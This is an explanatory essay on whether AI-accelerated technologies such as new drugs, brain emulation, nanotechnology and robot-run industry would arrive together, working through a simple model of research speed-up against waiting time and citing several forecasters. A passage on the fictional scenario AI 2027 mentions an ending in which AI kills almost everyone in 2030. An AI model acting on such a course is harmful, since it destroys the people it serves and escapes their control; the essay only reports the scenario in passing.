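A finished swarm would also need constant upkeep. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) discusses work by the astronomer Brian Lacki, who found that collisions would eventually destroy an unmaintained swarm.

Travel time determines when an interstellar probe project would be complete. At half the speed of light, probes would take about 200,000 years to cross the Milky Way and billions of years to reach the farthest galaxies within range. Faster probes would still take more than half as long to cross the Milky Way, because nothing can travel faster than light.

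## Would the discoveries arrive together?

AI was already settling famous conjectures in 2026, while an interstellar probe couldn't return data for more than twelve years after launch. Most other technologies would come in between. Some forecasters expect a burst of inventions within a year or two of superhuman AI, while others expect each field to move at its own pace, possibly for decades.

### One bottleneck in every field

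The case for a burst of discoveries is that every field is short of skilled researchers. AI that could replace them would end that shortage in chemistry, medicine and engineering at once. Fields that had progressed slowly for decades would then all start to speed up in the same year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the research group METR, forecasts near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of the existence of a vast population of superhuman AIs, in a prediction quoted in Epoch AI's essay. The word "or" means that one such technology could be enough, so the two need not arrive together for her forecast to be right.

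Cotra expects robots to follow just as closely. She told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably beat the best human experts at every remote job in the early 2030s. Maybe a year or two later, AI-controlled machines could be doing all the work of making more AI, including mining the raw materials and running the chip factories. If these dates are right, robot factories and nanotechnology would both arrive around the middle of the 2030s.

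*The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the EA Forum, reaches a similar result by simple division. It assumes that people would need up to 500 years to develop molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating probes and that superhuman AI would work 100 times as fast, which gives about five years. If ten of the 500 years were waiting time that AI could not shorten, the total would be almost 15 years.

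*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month account of an intelligence explosion, gives the most detailed schedule. The dates below come from the darker of its two endings, in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

| Date | Event | Time after superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | |
| End of 2028 | Factories make a million robots a month | 1 year |
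| Late 2029 | Cures exist for most diseases | 2 years |
| Mid-2030 | Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies | 2.5 years |
| By 2035 | Rings of satellites circle the Sun | Up to 7 years |

Even here the arrivals are spread over several years, and some of the later ones are only beginnings. A stored brain scan would still have to be turned into a working emulation. The satellites contain about three trillion tonnes of material, which is only about a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass, so the swarm would have to double about 27 more times to use up the planet.

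Some of the earlier dates look too early. A million robots a month is about 240 times the rate at which companies shipped humanoids in 2026, although the scenario includes other kinds of robots and governments in it convert existing factories. If most diseases had cures after two years, human trials would have less than a third of the time they now take for a single drug.

The authors no longer stand by all the dates. In November 2025 they added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. At the end of 2025 they replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario. But a later start would not by itself change the gaps between the inventions. If superintelligence arrived in 2032 and everything else took as long as in the scenario, the satellites would still arrive up to seven years after superintelligence.

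### How 118 years become 13 months

The scenario reaches superintelligence so soon because of a calculation in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). *Takeoff Forecast* starts with AI that can do all the coding in AI research, and estimates how long people alone would need to get from there to superintelligence with a fixed amount of computing power. It splits the path into three stages, with median estimates of 4, 19 and 95 years, or 118 in total. It then divides the time for each stage by the speed-up from AI, which rises from 5 times at the start to 2,000 times at the end. The median result for the whole path is about 13 months.

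The forecast's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, even assuming that the first stage begins in March 2027. The forecasters say it relies substantially on intuition.

The speed-up in this calculation already allows for the time experiments take. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI makes coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because people still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Later in *AI 2027*, 300,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, equivalent to 15 million people, but progress is only 50 times as fast because they lack computing power for experiments.

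It would therefore be a mistake to apply the speed-ups in AI research to other sciences. Experiments in AI research are computations, which better software can make faster, but a medical trial that counts bone fractures has to wait for them to happen. A forecast that covers several sciences has to estimate this waiting time separately from the rest of the work.

### Three imaginary technologies

The formula (T − W) / S + W is also a simple model of how the gap between two technologies changes when research speeds up. Here *work* means T − W, the years of research left at the ordinary pace, excluding waiting time. In this hypothetical example, technology A needs 30 years of work and half a year of waiting, B needs 60 years of work and 5 of waiting, and C needs 100 years of work and 0.1 of waiting. The table shows how many years each would take to arrive.

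| Speed-up | A | B | C | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | 65 | 100.1 | 34.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 11 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 5.06 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

The first tenfold speed-up removes 27 years from the gap between A and B. A further hundredfold speed-up removes only three more, because the gap can't fall below the four-and-a-half-year difference in waiting time. So a much smarter AI would hardly bring A and B closer together unless it also shortened the waiting.

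C moves from last place to first. It overtakes B at a speed-up of about 8 and A at 175. In general, a technology that needs more work but less waiting overtakes another when

speed-up = difference in work / difference in waiting time.

Under the same formula, a human brain emulation could, surprisingly, arrive before a new drug. A new drug takes about 14.5 years from the first idea, made up of 7.6 years of work that faster thinking can shorten and 6.9 years of trials that it can't. Suppose an emulation is 22 years away, with 17 years of work and five years of unavoidable waiting. The emulation would then arrive first at any speed-up above about five. With a speed-up of 40, it would take 5.4 years and the drug 7.1.

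Medicines could still arrive before emulations, since many drugs are already in trials and governments could shorten the trials by changing the rules. But someone who ranks technologies by how futuristic they seem could easily get the order wrong.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The model gives every technology the same speed-up, which is unlikely. If weak links limited B's field to a speed-up of 10 while A's field reached 1,000, A would arrive after half a year and B after 11 years. That gap of ten and a half years is larger than the gap when both fields have a speed-up of 10. Uneven acceleration can therefore leave two arrivals further apart than slower but more even acceleration would.

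New tools can also shorten the waiting time. Suppose the speed-up is 1,000 and, after two years, someone invents a tool that cuts B's remaining waiting time to a quarter. B then arrives after 2.8 years instead of 5.1, and the gap between A and B falls to a little over two years. If the tool took four years to invent, B would still take 4.3 years. New tools therefore bring arrivals together only if they are invented early, and many of them need slow experiments of their own.

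Some technologies depend on others. Suppose researchers can't start on C until B works. With a speed-up of 1,000, C then arrives after about 5.3 years and is last again, but only ten weeks behind B. The dependence delays C a great deal but makes the gap between B and C much shorter. But in a long chain, the waits add up. If five technologies each need the previous one and half a year of waiting, they would take at least two and a half years in total, however fast the AI thought.

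Brain scanning, space mining and larger laboratories may all depend on machines supplied by robot-run industry. If so, the technologies that need those machines could arrive close together, but several years after AI had automated research. Theorems, software and designs might then arrive in one cluster, and large physical projects in a later one.

Cotra's milestones fit this pattern. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes automating AI research from automating everything that goes into producing AI, such as chips, factories and power. In each case, AI reaches what she calls "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. She expects supremacy in research first, because AI from that stage could learn physical skills from much less data. She thinks that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, human involvement would hinder practically any physical goal,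 including terraforming a planet.

The gap between the two clusters depends largely on how soon automated production follows automated research. Cotra thinks this will probably take a year or two, while others expect it to take much longer.

### The case for decades

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee argue about when *self-sufficient AI* will exist. This is Cotra's term for AI with enough robots, factories and mines to keep expanding if every human died. Cotra says it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

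Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. Six years ago he thought such robots were about to be everywhere, because they already worked well. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and low profits held it back, though he doesn't know exactly why. Humanoid robots are far more complicated, and one whose elbow motor wore out every week would not be worth using.

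He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a robot that can do everything a person can and 100 million or a billion affordable ones. That fits production doubling every year. Starting from the roughly 50,000 humanoids that companies ship in 2026, annual production would reach 100 million robots in 11 years and a billion in a little over 14. If shipments continued to quadruple every year, as they have recently, this would take about five and a half to seven years. Neither calculation includes the time needed to make the robots reliable.

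Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run the factories. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Much of what those workers know, such as which settings prevent a particular fault, is not in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that smarter AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

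Cotra's reply seems right for knowledge that AI can pick up by watching workers or running the machines, but less convincing for reliability. To learn whether a motor lasts five years, engineers have to run it for five years or find a harsher test that predicts the same failures. They can test thousands of motors at once, and AI could probably design much better tests. But engineers would still have to wait for the results, and Lee's examples suggest that robotics involves a lot of this waiting.

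Lee and Cotra agree on more than their dates suggest. Lee accepts that AI could direct a whole society through cameras and earpieces, with people doing the physical work, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. On his view, technologies that mainly need thinking would therefore arrive at least ten years before those that need fully automated production. Cotra also mentions a route without robots, in which AI directs laboratory work to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Something like nanotechnology would then arrive before robot factories.

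Ege Erdil expects automation to take longer, with a median date of 2040 for all work. He has also argued that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy rather than by speeding up research. If he is right, AI would take over different kinds of work at different times instead of suddenly removing one bottleneck, and each field would speed up when AI reached the tasks that had been holding it back.

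A late start can also spread the arrivals out. Suppose two technologies are ten and forty years away at the ordinary pace, with no waiting time. If a tenfold speed-up started now, they would arrive after one and four years, three years apart. If it started in 14 years, around the end of 2040, the first would already have arrived after ten years. The second would arrive after 16.6 years, 6.6 years later than the first.

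Historical evidence has not settled this disagreement. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says that people who expect slow change point to the past 150 years, when frontier economies grew at about 2% a year as electricity, television and computers arrived. People who expect fast change look back 10,000 years and see growth speeding up. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, notes that forecasts of AI's peak effect on growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to more than 1,000% a year. Growth statistics are not a good guide to when particular inventions arrive, but a forecaster at the low end is unlikely to expect nanotechnology soon after AGI.

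### The six cases side by side

| Technology | Main delay | Estimated time after AGI | Who estimates it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | Choosing good questions | None, since major results came in 2026 | Based on results so far | High |
| New medicines | Trials in people | About 1 year for a drug that works very well, 7 to 9 for an ordinary one | Amodei for the shorter time, typical trial lengths for the longer | Medium |
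| Whole-brain emulation | Growing neurons and repeating failed attempts | 7 to 20 months after superintelligence, or about 3 years with 20 rounds of testing | A LessWrong memo for the shorter time, an illustrative calculation for the longer | Low |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Building several generations of tools | 1 to 2 years after superhuman AI, with sample schedules from 6 months to 12.5 years | Cotra for the shorter range, illustrative schedules for the longer | Very low |
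| Robot-run industry | Building factories and machinery | Once robots can replace workers, 2.4 to 4.3 years for today's economy to double its energy output, or about 16 days per doubling for a solar power system designed to copy itself quickly | Binder | Medium for the economy's first doubling, low for the solar design and for when robots can replace workers |
| Solar collectors around the Sun | Getting machines to Mercury, then copying them | First rings within 7 years of superintelligence, or 31 years from the start of mining to dismantle the planet | *AI 2027* for the rings, Armstrong and Sandberg for the planet | Low |

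The confidence ratings are judgements about how much evidence supports each estimate. Mathematics has the highest rating because AI has already produced results there. Nanotechnology has the lowest because nobody has built the first of the machines that the later ones depend on.

Some of these times are measured from AGI and others from superintelligence. If superintelligence comes a year after AGI, an emulation that takes three more years arrives four years after AGI, well before an ordinary new drug. If superintelligence comes ten years after AGI, the emulation arrives 13 years after AGI, and the drug probably arrives first, since human-level AI is enough to design it. The estimates for emulation and nanotechnology also assume that somebody wants the technology enough to pay for it, which may be one reason the Metaculus forecast for mind uploading within five years of AGI is only 1%.

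Still, the discoveries would arrive much closer together than they would without AI. At today's pace, titotal's guess of at least 60 years for nanotechnology puts it about 45 years after a new drug. If superintelligence comes a year after AGI and nanotechnology takes another three years (a middle guess), nanotechnology would arrive about three years before the drug.

### Within a decade or within months

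Whether these arrivals count as "together" depends on the length of time considered. Suppose two technologies are each equally likely to arrive at any time between six months and ten years after superintelligence, independently of each other. They would have a 78% chance of arriving within five years of each other, a 20% chance of arriving within one year, and a 5% chance of arriving within three months.

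For four such technologies, the chance that all arrive within a five-year period is about 35%, and the chance that all arrive within a single year is 0.4%. People who agree on these odds could still disagree about whether the technologies would arrive together. A historian might reasonably say they would, because a decade is short compared with the history of science, but a government that had to write safety rules for each technology would probably say they wouldn't.

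The word also causes confusion about forecasts, because two dates can move together even if the arrivals are years apart. Suppose nanotechnology always comes one year after AGI and emulation always comes six years after it. If AGI arrives in 2030, the dates are 2031 and 2036, and if it arrives in 2045, they are 2046 and 2051. News that makes the expected date of AGI ten years earlier also makes the other two dates ten years earlier, but they remain five years apart.

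This remains true if the delays are uncertain. Suppose the date of AGI has a standard deviation of eight years, and the delays from AGI to the two technologies have independent standard deviations of two and four years. The correlation between their arrival dates is then

8² / √((8² + 2²) × (8² + 4²)) ≈ 0.87.

With a correlation that high, the two forecasts would rise and fall almost together. The correlation comes from the shared uncertainty about AGI and does not depend on the average gap, which could be five months or fifty years.

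The mathematical results of 2026 are a good reason to expect many technologies sooner, because they are evidence that capable AI researchers may arrive sooner. They are much weaker evidence that the technologies will arrive close together. Solving the six problems involved almost none of the waiting that a drug trial or a solar farm requires, so we can learn little from their sudden solution about how the delays in those fields compare.

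### Bostrom on the order of arrival

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that people's chances of surviving powerful technologies can depend heavily on the order in which those technologies arrive. His main example is nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first and people keep it under control, it could help them deal with the dangers of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it without that help and then still face the risks of superintelligence.

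Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe without help from superintelligence and 1% with it, while superintelligence carries a 20% risk in either order. If both technologies arrive, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 72% if nanotechnology comes first and about 79% if superintelligence does.

Bostrom was also wary of speeding up work on brain emulation, because partial knowledge of the brain might let people build AI that used some of the brain's methods before anyone could copy a whole brain. He thought such AI could be especially hard to make safe. This worry matters less if AI arrives first and then develops emulation.

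An intelligence explosion would probably produce the order Bostrom prefers, with superintelligence arriving before nanotechnology, but it also raises the question of whether weapons would arrive before the defences against them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes bioweapons and drone swarms among the dangers of a technology explosion. Weapon makers can often skip the safety tests that vaccines need. Suppose a weapon needs ten years of work and five weeks of waiting, and the defence against it needs five years of work and nine months of trials, about as long as the COVID vaccines took. At today's pace, the defence would be ready more than four years before the weapon. If the work went 100 times faster but the waiting and trials took as long as before, the weapon would be ready about seven months before the defence.

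Bostrom's proposed response is *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Funders can already influence the order in which technologies arrive by deciding which fields get researchers, but this would be much less effective if AI researchers were plentiful. In the model, reducing technology A's speed-up from 1,000 to 100 delays it by only about three months.

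Controlling equipment would be more effective. If a government kept a necessary machine from a laboratory for a year, and nobody found a way around the restriction, the technology would arrive a year later regardless of the speed-up. But other countries might supply the machine or build the technology themselves. Even a temporary delay could change the order, however. In the weapon example, eight months would be enough for the defence to come first.

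The other option is to start the slow parts of protective research early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) similarly recommends building AI tools for better collective decisions and having them in wide use before the explosion is under way. The same reasoning applies to experiments. If researchers finished two of technology B's five years of waiting before AGI arrived, B would come two years sooner after AGI at any speed-up. They could do this only for experiments they already knew how to design, such as following thousands of people for years to find out which signs of ageing predict death.
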